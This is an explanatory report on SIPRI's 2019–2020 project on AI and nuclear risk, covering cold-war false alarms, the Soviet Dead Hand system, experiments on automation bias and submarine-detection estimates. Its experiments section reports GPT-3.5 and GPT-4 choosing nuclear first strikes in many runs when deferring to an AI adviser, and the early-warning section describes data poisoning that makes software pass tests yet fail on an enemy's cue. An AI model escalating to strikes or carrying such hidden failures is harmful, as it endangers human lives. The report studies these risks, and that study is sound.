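# SIPRI's 2019–2020 Project on Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk

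## The project, its publications and its terms

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute in Solna, Sweden, that has studied conflict, armaments and arms control since 1966, working from open sources. Between May 2019 and June 2020 it published three volumes of expert essays and a final report on how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect nuclear deterrence and the likelihood of nuclear war. Its researchers concluded that AI alone would probably not start a nuclear war, but that states could make one more likely by alarming one another with AI or adopting it too early. They recommended agreed limits on AI in nuclear forces and more openness between nuclear-armed states.

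### How the project ran

The project's formal name was "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability". Carnegie Corporation of New York funded it with a $400,000 grant, one of eight chosen from 50 proposals and announced in *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security*. The foundation's record of grants to SIPRI dates the award to 7 September 2017 and gives its length as 30 months, though SIPRI described a two-year project. SIPRI announced at the time that Vincent Boulanin, who worked on emerging technologies, and Lora Saalman, who directed its China programme, would lead the work. Petr Topychkanov, a specialist in nuclear arms control, and Fei Su, a researcher on China, helped to run the workshops.

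Each workshop lasted two days. Experts gave panel talks and worked in smaller groups on scenarios of how military AI might make a crisis worse and how governments might prevent that. Three of the workshops each focused on one region, but none was attended only by people from that region. SIPRI listed Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and Israeli participants among the 35 or more in Stockholm, and Indians, Pakistanis, Russians and Americans attended the Beijing workshop. The Colombo workshop had over 30 participants (SIPRI 2019). SIPRI deliberately mixed the regions at the last workshop, in New York, which had over 25 experts from eleven countries (SIPRI 2019).

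Boulanin (2019) edited the Euro-Atlantic volume of essays, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Saalman (2019) edited the East Asian volume and Topychkanov (2020) the South Asian one, both under the same title. Most of the essays grew out of workshop talks, and the contributors wrote in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their governments or employers. The project's final publication was a synthesis report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), by Boulanin, Saalman, Topychkanov, Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson, a research assistant.

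| Publication | Date | Contributors | Workshop behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume I, Euro-Atlantic | May 2019 | 14 | Stockholm, 22–23 May 2018 |
| Volume II, East Asian | October 2019 | 13 | Beijing, 6–7 September 2018, with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations |
| Volume III, South Asian | April 2020 | 8 | Colombo, 25–26 February 2019, with the Pathfinder Foundation |
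| Synthesis report | June 2020 | 5 authors | All three, plus New York, 8–9 May 2019, with the EastWest Institute |

SIPRI had promised the final report for autumn 2019, but it came out more than half a year late. A footnote in the report wrongly dates volume III to April 2019. The volume's title page and preface both give April 2020, and Saalman still listed it as forthcoming in October 2019.

### The gap and the questions

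In 2017 and 2018 much of the debate on military AI concerned lethal autonomous weapons, machines that could select and attack targets without a human operator. Governments were discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that does not deal with nuclear arms. A small literature on AI and nuclear strategy had also begun to appear. In 2017 Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer wrote on autonomous weapons and strategic stability, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press wrote on how new technology was exposing nuclear forces to attack. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn published a RAND study on AI and the risk of nuclear war. Boulanin and colleagues thought these works were too few, too often centred on the West and too abstract. They wanted evidence about particular countries, and scenarios set in particular places.

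The subject was older than that literature suggests, since SIPRI had published the book *Arms and Artificial Intelligence* in 1987. The gap was also slow to close. When Carnegie Corporation of New York gave SIPRI a further grant in September 2024 to study AI and nuclear escalation, it observed that most analysis still dealt with the overall problem and had not worked out how the danger varies with context. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025) continued SIPRI's work on the subject, again with Carnegie funding.

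The synthesis report takes up four questions, one to a chapter:

1. What can AI do, and what could nuclear-armed states gain from present and foreseeable advances?
2. Why, and how heavily, are those states investing in it? Do they have concrete plans for it in their nuclear forces, and do the regions differ?
3. What might military AI do to strategic stability and nuclear risk, and does the answer change from region to region?
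4. How could states reduce or prevent the risks, within regions and across them?

All four started from the hypothesis that the effect of military AI will differ by region. Boulanin and colleagues expected the effect to depend on the size and sophistication of conventional and nuclear arsenals, the speed at which states adopt technology, geographic and political tensions, whether rivals are technologically equal, and how settled their strategic relationship is. The hypothesis is loose, because nobody weighted the factors or specified a result that would count against it. A project that gathers its essays region by region, from different people on different topics, will also find some regional differences whatever AI's actual effects. It is more informative to ask whether the differences match those factors.

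### Deterrence, second strike and strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence keeps a state from attacking by threatening it with retaliation it could not bear. The threat works only if the state making it has a second-strike capability, meaning it can absorb a nuclear strike and still retaliate. During the cold war, the United States and the Soviet Union each had this capability. Strategists called the result mutually assured destruction, because whichever side fired first would also be destroyed and so had no reason to attack.

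To keep such a capability, both superpowers spread their weapons across bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, put missiles in hardened silos or made them mobile, and built early-warning networks of satellites and radars to detect an attack. They also needed communications that would carry an order to retaliate within minutes or hours. Both came to rely on launch on warning, a posture in which leaders may order retaliation while the enemy's missiles are still in flight. This protects their own missiles but means a false alarm can do more damage.

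Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a state owns 100 warheads, an attacker can destroy 90 per cent of them before launch, and missile defences stop half of the rest. Five get through, which may be enough to deter. If better surveillance lets the attacker destroy 98 per cent, only one gets through. With the same improvement, the number getting through from a state with 1,500 warheads would fall from 75 to 15, which would probably still deter. The same advance in finding targets can therefore matter much more to a small nuclear power than to a large one. Neither state can observe the attacker's percentage directly, so each has to guess it. AI makes the guess harder because, as Boulanin pointed out, it is software, which outsiders cannot count or photograph like missiles.

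Boulanin and colleagues took their definition of strategic stability from the American official Edward Warner. It combines crisis stability, the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first, with arms race stability, the absence of any incentive to build up nuclear forces. Strengthening one can weaken the other. For example, a state that doubles its arsenal to survive a surprise attack may feel less pressure to strike first in a crisis while driving its rival to build more weapons.

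The SIPRI authors also used a definition by Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russia's nuclear forces, which was the only one the regional volumes had relied on. It says that strategic stability exists when countries are confident that no adversary could undermine their deterrent. Podvig did not champion the term himself, as the title of his 2012 essay, "The myth of strategic stability", indicates. He also addressed the New York workshop (Podvig 2019, *Nuclear command and control and AI*). The SIPRI authors read his definition as covering threats by nuclear, conventional or any other means, which is why their study of nuclear war includes drones and cyberattacks.

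Topychkanov reported a continuing dispute over whether strategic stability, a cold war concept, applies to South Asia at all. He thought the narrow definition, in which neither side has reason to strike first or expects the other to, might still apply there, but that broader post-cold war definitions had limited use. Many Indian authors also object to the "South Asia" framing because it leaves out China, the rival they worry about most.

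Boulanin and colleagues also defined "nuclear weapon systems" broadly, which affects how to read nearly every claim in the project. The term covered warheads and the missiles, aircraft and submarines that deliver them, as well as nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order or withhold nuclear use), early warning, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. They also counted as relevant some weapons with no nuclear role of their own: long-range precision missiles, combat aircraft with and without crews, and missile defences. When they called it "beyond dispute" that AI would affect nuclear weapons and postures, they meant this whole set, so a program that sorts drone photographs is enough to make the statement true. The statement does not settle the much harder question of whether any state would let software near a launch decision.

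### Machine learning and autonomy as of 2020

The project concentrated on two branches of AI. One was machine learning, a way of making software without writing out the rules. Engineers give a system large numbers of examples, and it finds statistical relationships that it can apply to new cases. The idea dates from the 1950s, when AI research began, but it advanced quickly only in the 2010s. By then engineers had enough data and computing power to use neural networks, which are layered programs loosely inspired by the brain. A refinement by Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto also made these networks much better than older methods at recognizing patterns. A system that picks out faces in photographs can in principle pick out missile launchers in satellite images or a submarine in underwater sound. Similar software can sort intelligence, flag anomalies or plan military logistics.

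Boulanin and colleagues stressed that the systems are opaque and brittle. They are opaque because engineers can see what goes in and what comes out, but often cannot explain how one led to the other. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency added, in volume I, that armed forces therefore cannot certify them with existing methods of testing. They are brittle because they work reliably only on the tasks and in the conditions for which engineers prepared them. The report cites two experiments on image recognition. In one, Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures so slightly that a person would see no change, but the software then mislabelled them completely, an error comparable to labelling a lion as a car. In the other, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced images that meant nothing to a human viewer, but in which the software identified familiar objects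 with over 99 per cent confidence. An enemy could exploit such errors to fool a targeting system. Hagström also noted that many of the most important military problems have produced few examples for the systems to learn from.

Autonomy is the ability of a machine to carry out a task without human input once someone has switched it on. A system can do this without machine learning by following fixed rules, and nuclear forces have used that kind of automation for decades. Machine learning allows systems to act alone in less predictable surroundings. How autonomous a system is depends on whether one measures how closely a person supervises it, how well it copes with the unexpected, or which of its functions run by themselves. A drone may fly itself home but still need a human to choose its targets. Autonomy appeals to armed forces because it offers speed, endurance and the ability to operate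 where an enemy jams radio links, which matters a good deal for underwater systems.

The project dealt with narrow AI, programs built for one kind of task. Boulanin and colleagues set aside artificial general intelligence, software that would match people at every kind of task, and wrote that even the most optimistic researchers expected it to remain science fiction "for the foreseeable future". That was a strong claim even then, and the article they cited for it was about Ray Kurzweil, who expected the "singularity" by 2045. In Boulanin's summary, the Euro-Atlantic contributors worried less about machines escaping control than about officers overlooking the limits of the machines they had. Since then, the field's focus has shifted from single-task programs to general-purpose language models, which companies run as agents that write software and work for hours with little supervision. These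 models do not fit the 2020 description of narrow AI, but their makers still cannot fully explain how they reach a given output.

### The evidence, and the state left out

The publications draw on several kinds of evidence, which differ in strength. Historical cases, mainly false alarms in cold war early-warning systems, show that a particular failure happened and how people caught it, but not how often such failures occur, and they involve older technology. Technical analysis can show what a sensor or an algorithm could do and where physics or missing data would stop it, but not whether any government will fund it. Workshop scenarios show which chains of events specialists find believable. They don't include probabilities, and a group asked to imagine an escalation will generally produce one.

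Policy documents and expert essays are the main source on what states intend, but secrecy limits them. In SIPRI's press release on the synthesis report, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Boulanin conceded that answers on when, how and by whom AI would enter nuclear forces "can only be speculative", because the nuclear-armed states had not been open about it. The essays help to fill this gap, but they also reflect what each writer chose to look at. In volume I, the essay on the United States is all about machine learning and the one on Russia is mostly about autonomy. Boulanin suggested that this might reflect a real difference between the two countries, though it might also reflect a difference between the essayists.

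When SIPRI announced the grant, it promised to study all nine nuclear-armed states, but the synthesis report covers eight: China, France, India, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Boulanin and colleagues left out Israel, the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, because it is not a declared nuclear power and neither confirms nor denies having the weapons. The choice is understandable, since the country chapters depend on what governments publish, but it limits the evidence for the regional hypothesis. Israelis attended the Stockholm workshop, and in the preface to the synthesis report SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, names the Middle East together with South Asia as a place where nuclear rivalries are growing. Yet SIPRI held no workshop on the Middle East and published no volume on it, so the region is missing from the project's comparison.

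## Historical cases and experiments: false alarms in early warning

During the cold war the United States and the Soviet Union both automated much of the work of detecting a nuclear attack, and both had serious false alarms. The SIPRI project's main account of them is an essay in volume I by John Borrie, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. It covers three cases, from 1979, 1980 and 1983, which Boulanin and colleagues also used in the synthesis report. People at the workshops in Stockholm and New York then asked how the 1983 case might go if the warning came from a system built with machine learning.

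### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at three American nuclear command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. While senior officers from the three posts conferred to assess the threat, the land-based missile force received a preliminary warning and all of North America's air-defence interceptors went on alert. The officers then checked the raw satellite and radar data, found no sign of missiles and called off the alert. The computers had displayed a simulated attack. Borrie writes that someone had mistakenly loaded an exercise tape onto a computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning network. Boulanin and colleagues say only that the simulation had "inexplicably" got into the live display.

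The next alarm came at 02.26 on 3 June 1980. By Borrie's account, NORAD commanders telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A few minutes later they called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell Carter, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, when a third call reported a false alarm. Missile and bomber crews had already gone on alert. There were grounds for doubt, because the number of missiles on the displays kept changing and the raw data again showed no attack. Technicians eventually traced the fault to a failed computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

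At about half past midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, showed five missiles coming from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, checked the other available information with his team, but it was inconclusive. He still told his superiors that the alarm was false. He knew that the system had technical weaknesses, and he later explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He was right, as the system had mistaken light reflected off clouds for missile exhaust.

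In the American cases, officers could check the alarm against sensors the fault had not affected. This practice, called "dual phenomenology", compares independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile in flight. It is expensive, and the Soviet network did not always have it. Petrov had to rely on his idea of what an American attack would look like, and the false alarm happened not to match it. If the fault had put 2,200 missiles on his screen, as the failed chip did at NORAD, the same reasoning would have suggested a real attack.

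### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

Soviet leaders had another worry in the early 1980s. The United States was building up its forces, and President Ronald Reagan had proposed a defence against missiles. They feared that an American first strike could kill them and destroy most of their weapons before anyone ordered a launch, and that the planned defences would stop whatever remained. In 1985 they brought into service a semi-automatic system that could set off retaliation without them. Western writers call it Dead Hand and Russian sources call it Perimetr. Boulanin and colleagues set out its logic as a chain of if–then conditions, following the journalist David Hoffman, and Borrie describes the sensors and the final step:

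1. Someone in authority had to switch the system on. Otherwise it did nothing.
2. Once on, it checked whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, reportedly by measuring ground tremors, radiation and air pressure.
3. If one had, it checked whether the link to the General Staff's war room still worked. If it did, the system took no action, because the leaders were presumably alive and could give the order themselves.
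4. If the link was dead, the system passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing most of the normal chain of command.
5. Those officers could then fire rockets that broadcast launch orders by radio to missile silos, submarines and bombers.

Borrie uses "Perimetr" only for the signal rockets and "Dead Hand" for the whole arrangement, while Boulanin and colleagues treat the terms as two names for one system. Either way, people had to act at the start and end of the system's operation.

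Soviet officials apparently thought the system would make a crisis safer. Leaders could switch it on and wait, with less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning, because they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died. But the Soviets kept the system secret, so it could not make the Americans more cautious.

The conditions were also less independent than they look. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident near Moscow while the system was on, it could have both set off the sensors and cut the link to the General Staff, leaving only the officers in the bunker to prevent a launch. Hoffman suggested that crews who had drilled repeatedly on a checklist would follow it. Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, argued much the same about American missile crews, whom he considered part of an automated system.

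The United States had similar signal rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, but never connected them to sensors and launch conditions as the Soviet Union did. American officials feared that a malfunction could cause a nuclear catastrophe, and they probably also felt less need for such a system. Borrie notes that the Soviet Union struggled to match American warning satellites and had less extensive radar coverage, so its leaders had more reason to fear detecting an attack too late.

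Perimetr's current status is unclear. According to some accounts it still operates, and there are reports of upgrades, but Boulanin and colleagues could not tell whether the upgrades involved AI. They described President Vladimir Putin's 2018 hints that it might be active again as unsubstantiated.

In August 2019 two American specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build its own version of the Soviet system. In "America needs a 'Dead Hand'", they argued that new missiles were leaving a president too little time to respond, and called for a fully automated command system based on machine learning. Boulanin and colleagues treated the proposal as an exception to general agreement among nuclear-weapon experts that machine learning should stay out of nuclear command and control. They thought that engineers did not understand machine-learning software well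 enough to trust it there, and that ordinary rule-based programs would do if a state wanted more automation. The Soviet rules, whatever their dangers, were simple enough for an engineer to check one by one. Software that learned to recognize a nuclear attack would need examples to train on, and there are no recordings of a real attack.

### What machine learning changes

Machine learning is more likely to be used in early warning than in the launch decision. Boulanin and colleagues expected it to let sensors recognize objects and unusual movements on their own, and to let software find connections across large, very different sets of intelligence data, a task known as data fusion. It might also help predict an attack by detecting signs that an opponent was preparing its weapons. These uses could give commanders a clearer picture and more time. Borrie wrote in 2019 that it would be surprising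 if armed forces were not already using such techniques for detection and warning, though secrecy made it hard to judge how far they had gone.

Of these uses, prediction seems the least reliable. Satellites can detect the heat of a launch, but preparations for an attack can look much like an exercise or a defensive alert.

The new software also brings new faults. It is brittle, so unusual weather or lighting might mislead it. An enemy could also tamper with its training data, a tactic called data poisoning, so that the system passed its tests and failed only when the enemy wanted it to. Engineers would also have to train warning software partly on simulated attacks, and any mistaken assumption in the simulation would carry over into the software.

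The extra time might not reach the people who need it, either. Boulanin and colleagues pointed out that faster information also speeds up fighting, which pressures commanders to automate still more. Conventional war now offers some evidence of this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that American commanders in the war against Iran used an AI system, Maven Smart System, to get targeting information in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

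Two of the three false alarms in older systems had little to do with how the software recognized an attack. An exercise tape or a broken chip could feed false data into a machine-learning system just as easily. Petrov's alarm is closer to the problem machine learning raises, because it was an error of recognition. A machine-learning system might have avoided it if its training data had included sunlit clouds seen from that angle, and might have failed otherwise. The old cases also show how much it helps to be able to trace a fault. Technicians could find and replace the bad chip, but with a neural network they might know only that it had given a wrong answer.

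Three cases also cannot show how reliably people catch false alarms, because they are only the alarms that became public. Even if they were a fair sample, people who caught just 37 per cent of false alarms would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty.

### How human supervision fails

Most plans for AI in nuclear forces keep a person in charge, so it matters how well people supervise machines. Boulanin and colleagues described several ways this supervision can fail. People may accept a machine's output without checking it (automation bias), or ignore or override correct output (under-trust). In the out-of-the-loop problem, a person who has been watching a machine do the work cannot understand the situation quickly enough to take over in an emergency.

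Kahn and colleagues' example of under-trust is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

The report illustrates the out-of-the-loop problem with two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which American Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, the political scientists Horowitz and Kahn (2023) count three deaths and trace the incidents to an error in an automated aid, made worse by an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. That also sounds like automation bias, and the two are hard to separate in practice, because people who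 habitually trust a system pay less attention to it and are then less able to step in.

An officer who has learned to doubt the machine is better able to stop a false alarm, but may also dismiss a real warning.

### The dispute over a new Petrov incident

Workshop participants discussed a scenario in which an early-warning system built with machine learning wrongly reports an attack and commanders have minutes to decide whether to launch. Some thought automation bias would make this more dangerous than the 1983 false alarm, because a learned system would detect missiles better than the older software, so operators would regard it as safer and see less need to check it. Borrie had similarly questioned whether people used to reliable smartphones and virtual assistants would have Petrov's scepticism.

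A Russian expert disagreed, saying that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert have procedures for dealing with them. He said these states would cross-check several systems and would not authorize a launch based on one system or one type of system. Boulanin and colleagues support this with a 2006 statement by Russia's mission to the United Nations, issued when Petrov received an award. They infer that states using machine learning would probably combine several warning systems with different algorithms and training data.

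An invented example shows why that last condition matters. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Over a million days there will be about one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so when the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 0.1 per cent. If a second system has the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first's, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days. When both alarms sound, the chance of a real attack is then about 50 per cent.

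If *p* is the daily chance of attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If two independent systems with these rates both raise an alarm, *d* and *f* are squared.

The calculation changes if the systems tend to make the same mistakes. For example, two programs trained on the same simulated attacks might both misread the same unusual reflection. The table varies only how often the second system repeats the first one's false alarm.

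| Chance that the second system repeats a false alarm | Chance that a double alarm is a real attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | about 50% |
| 1% | about 9% |
| 10% | about 1% |
| 100% (always the same error) | about 0.1% |

If the second system repeats even one in ten of the first system's false alarms, most of the benefit of having it disappears. If it repeats all of them, the second alarm adds no information, but seeing two systems agree will probably make the officer more confident. Data fusion could have the same effect. Software that merges satellite and radar data into one score may be more accurate, but it can also hide the kind of disagreement between sensors that exposed the American false alarms.

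Even if a single system were accurate enough to give a false alarm only once in 100,000 days, about ten in eleven of its alarms would still be false. The false alarms would also come about 270 years apart, so most officers would never see one and would have little reason to suspect that their first alarm was a mistake.

Other participants replied to the Russian expert that some states might lack the money or the will for such safeguards. They repeatedly gave North Korea as the example of an insecure state that might put machine learning into its warning systems too early. Horowitz (2026) has since made the related argument that states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. He presents this as an early assessment, with much still uncertain.

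Boulanin and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the North Korean example. In 2020 North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly had neither early-warning systems nor operationally deployed nuclear weapons, so a Petrov incident there seemed unlikely except in a deep crisis or a war. That exception matters because an alarm is more likely to be right when an attack is already plausible. In the example, if the daily chance of attack rose to one in a thousand, a single alarm would be right about half the time. But leaders in a crisis do not know the true chance of attack, and if fear leads them to overestimate it, they will also overestimate the chance that the alarm is real.

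Another objection applies to rich states. As warning systems become more complex, their operators may find it harder to tell whether an alarm comes from a real attack, a malfunction or an enemy's interference. Adding systems to cross-check one another makes this worse. Borrie cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that backup components can cause accidents by making a system more complicated.

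One workshop participant concluded that the people who run early warning should not also authorize launches. Borrie makes a similar point by comparing the system to a dumb-bell, with detection at one end, the launch of weapons at the other and human judgement as the bar between them. Both ends are already highly automated. He worries that software will spread inwards from each end until the two meet, even if governments promise to keep a person in control. That person would still nominally be in control but would have no independent basis for judgement.

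### Experiments on trust in machine advice

The workshop participants were guessing how people would treat a machine's warning. Researchers have since tested this, mostly with easier decisions. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds with feedback, respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's, with some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether that adviser had finished its testing and training.

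Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in machines. The differences are fairly small, though, and few people were at the top of the scale, with only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answering both AI knowledge questions correctly. The measure also counts every change of answer, including changes that followed good advice, so it reflects willingness to follow a machine more directly than it reflects bias.

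In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

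The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the civilians in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. Some participants may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the machine, but the design could not distinguish between the two.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers, so the civilians may have had more reason to take advice. A gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots were in common use. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably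 not representative of the average military right now".

People can also make both kinds of mistake in the same task. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. Fact-checking is very different from early warning, but the experiment suggests that an officer might stop looking closely at the data without fully trusting the machine.

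Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, reports the experiment closest to Petrov's situation, though it is one of the smallest. It showed 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, and participants had 1 minute 45 seconds to estimate the risk and decide whether to strike first. Some participants had an AI adviser, whose advice Tao had written in advance. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators did not look alarming, but participants with the AI adviser read that there was a 67 per cent chance of attack and that they should strike.

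The launch rate was 31.4 per cent among participants whose AI adviser had been reliable until then, 8.8 per cent among those with no AI, and 9.1 per cent among those who had seen the AI make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis. These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean 11, 3 and 4 launches, so a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. Most participants reported no relevant expertise, and a survey cannot reproduce the stakes of a real decision. Tao also did not include a group that received the same advice from a human, so participants may have been deferring to advice in general.

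Tao also ran the scenarios on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times per condition. With no AI adviser, neither launched in the final crisis. With a reliable one, GPT-3.5 launched in 90 per cent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 per cent. Both models are now old, and ten runs is very few, but the result is relevant to using several systems to check one another. If one model's input includes another's assessment, their agreement is weak evidence that the assessment is correct. Tao therefore recommends running such systems separately and training them differently.

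The results for the group that had seen the AI fail are consistent with a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when a machine was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better warning software could therefore make its operators less careful. If it almost never failed in service, they would have to see it fail in exercises to stay careful. Tao found that one staged failure was enough, but participants saw it only minutes before the test, and he did not measure how long the effect lasted.

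## Technical analysis: surveillance, submarine detection and strikes on nuclear forces

Software that helps a state spot an incoming attack could also help it find the weapons its opponent would retaliate with. Boulanin and colleagues drew on earlier writing and their workshops to identify four uses of AI that could upset nuclear deterrence. Remote sensing that exposes submarines and conventional strikes both threaten nuclear forces before they can launch. The other two uses are better missile and air defences, and autonomous vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. Armed forces keep the performance of their sensors and weapons secret, but outsiders can use physics and engineering to check part of the argument about submarines and conventional strikes.

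### Why submarines are hard to find

Ballistic missile submarines are nuclear-powered vessels that can fire long-range nuclear missiles from underwater. Boulanin and colleagues described them as the launchers most likely to survive an attack, because they have the world's oceans to hide in and sensors work poorly underwater. An enemy that does not know where they are cannot count on destroying them before they fire. Some analysts think these submarines helped stabilize the cold war for this reason.

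Radio waves and light fade quickly in sea water, so navies mainly search for submarines with sound. Stefanick (2025) reviewed these methods and their limits in *Undersea nuclear forces*. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propellers without revealing the listener, but modern submarines are very quiet. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. The submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, so it has time to avoid the searcher. Sensors can detect a submarine's distortion of the earth's magnetic field only from nearby. A submarine's wake can disturb the surface in ways that radar sometimes detects, but Stefanick knew of no evidence that radar could reliably find a submarine moving slowly at great depth in the open ocean. He notes that submarines have such difficulty detecting one another that they occasionally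 collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009.

The searcher also has to decide whether a faint sound is a submarine or background noise. Stefanick writes that searching a large area involves thousands or millions of these decisions an hour. Nearly all of them concern noise, so, as in early warning, even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms. For example, a hypothetical system that made a million decisions an hour and mistook noise for a submarine once in 100,000 would raise 240 false alarms a day, which the navy would have to check. Operators can make the software less sensitive, but then it misses quiet submarines. A longer row of microphones helps but needs a larger vehicle to carry or tow it.

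AI might improve this trade-off by recognizing fainter patterns, but the gain in range would be modest. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. Software that recognized a signal half as strong would therefore detect the same submarine from about 41 per cent farther away. A navy could cancel that gain by halving the sound power its submarine emits. Sound in a real ocean bends and scatters, so this is only a rough estimate. Stefanick also doubts that better processing will make up for quieter submarines.

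### Searching with cheap vehicles

The argument that submarines are becoming vulnerable depends more on many mediocre sensors than on one excellent one. Boulanin and colleagues wrote that autonomous underwater vehicles might stay out for months, enter areas too dangerous for crews, and be cheap enough to deploy in large numbers. Machine learning could let each vehicle analyse its own recordings, which would be necessary because operators cannot control a vehicle remotely over long distances in deep water.

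Search theory gives a simple estimate of how many vehicles a navy would need. If vehicles search at random, the chance of detecting one submarine is 1 − e^(−*Nvwt*/*A*), where *N* is the number of vehicles, *v* their speed, *w* the width of the strip each one covers, *t* the search time and *A* the area. If each vehicle travels at 9 km an hour and detects any submarine within 5 km, it covers a strip 10 km wide, or 2,160 square kilometres a day. Stefanick puts the area open to American submarines at tens of millions of square kilometres. In an area of 20 million square kilometres, about 9,300 vehicles would have a 63 per cent chance of finding a particular submarine in a day. A 95 per cent chance would take about 28,000.

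These numbers are illustrative and probably make the search look easier than it would be. They assume no false alarms, and 5 km may be too long a detection range for a small vehicle listening for a quiet submarine. Better software matters because doubling the detection range would halve the fleet required, but a navy would still have to power, maintain and replace thousands of vehicles. After finding a submarine, the navy would also have to track it until an attack was possible.

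Boulanin and colleagues reported "extreme scepticism" among naval experts, who raised the same two difficulties: the sea distorts and muffles signals, and a small vehicle's sensors are hard to make effective and to place where they are useful. Autonomy also remains a problem. Furgolle (2026), writing for Ifri, a French institute of international relations, describes the move from automated underwater vehicles to fully autonomous ones as "still in its infancy". Navies are nevertheless investing. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China was pursuing both large underwater vehicles and smaller, cheaper ones, and that its wider undersea build-up could offset a long-standing American advantage.

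### Chokepoints, trailing and small fleets

Searching is much easier where a submarine must pass through a narrow stretch of water to reach or leave its patrol area. With the same invented figures, six vehicles side by side would cover a strait 60 km wide. Boulanin and colleagues considered it plausible that autonomous vehicles could form a virtual barrier there and alert other forces when a submarine crossed it. They thought vehicles might also trail a submarine after detecting it, but that this would be much harder because navies already have procedures for shaking off pursuers. If a vehicle had a 95 per cent chance of keeping contact through each day, its chance of an unbroken trail over 30 days would be only 21 per cent.

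Better submarine detection would most threaten countries with small fleets. Boulanin and colleagues named China, France, India and the United Kingdom, which have few ballistic missile submarines and must use routes that an opponent could watch. They found that Chinese experts were especially concerned. The next table, again using invented probabilities, shows how the number of boats at sea affects the chance that an attacker locates all of them at once. It assumes that the attacker has the same independent chance of locating each boat.

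| Chance of locating each boat | One boat at sea | Two boats | Four boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 66% |

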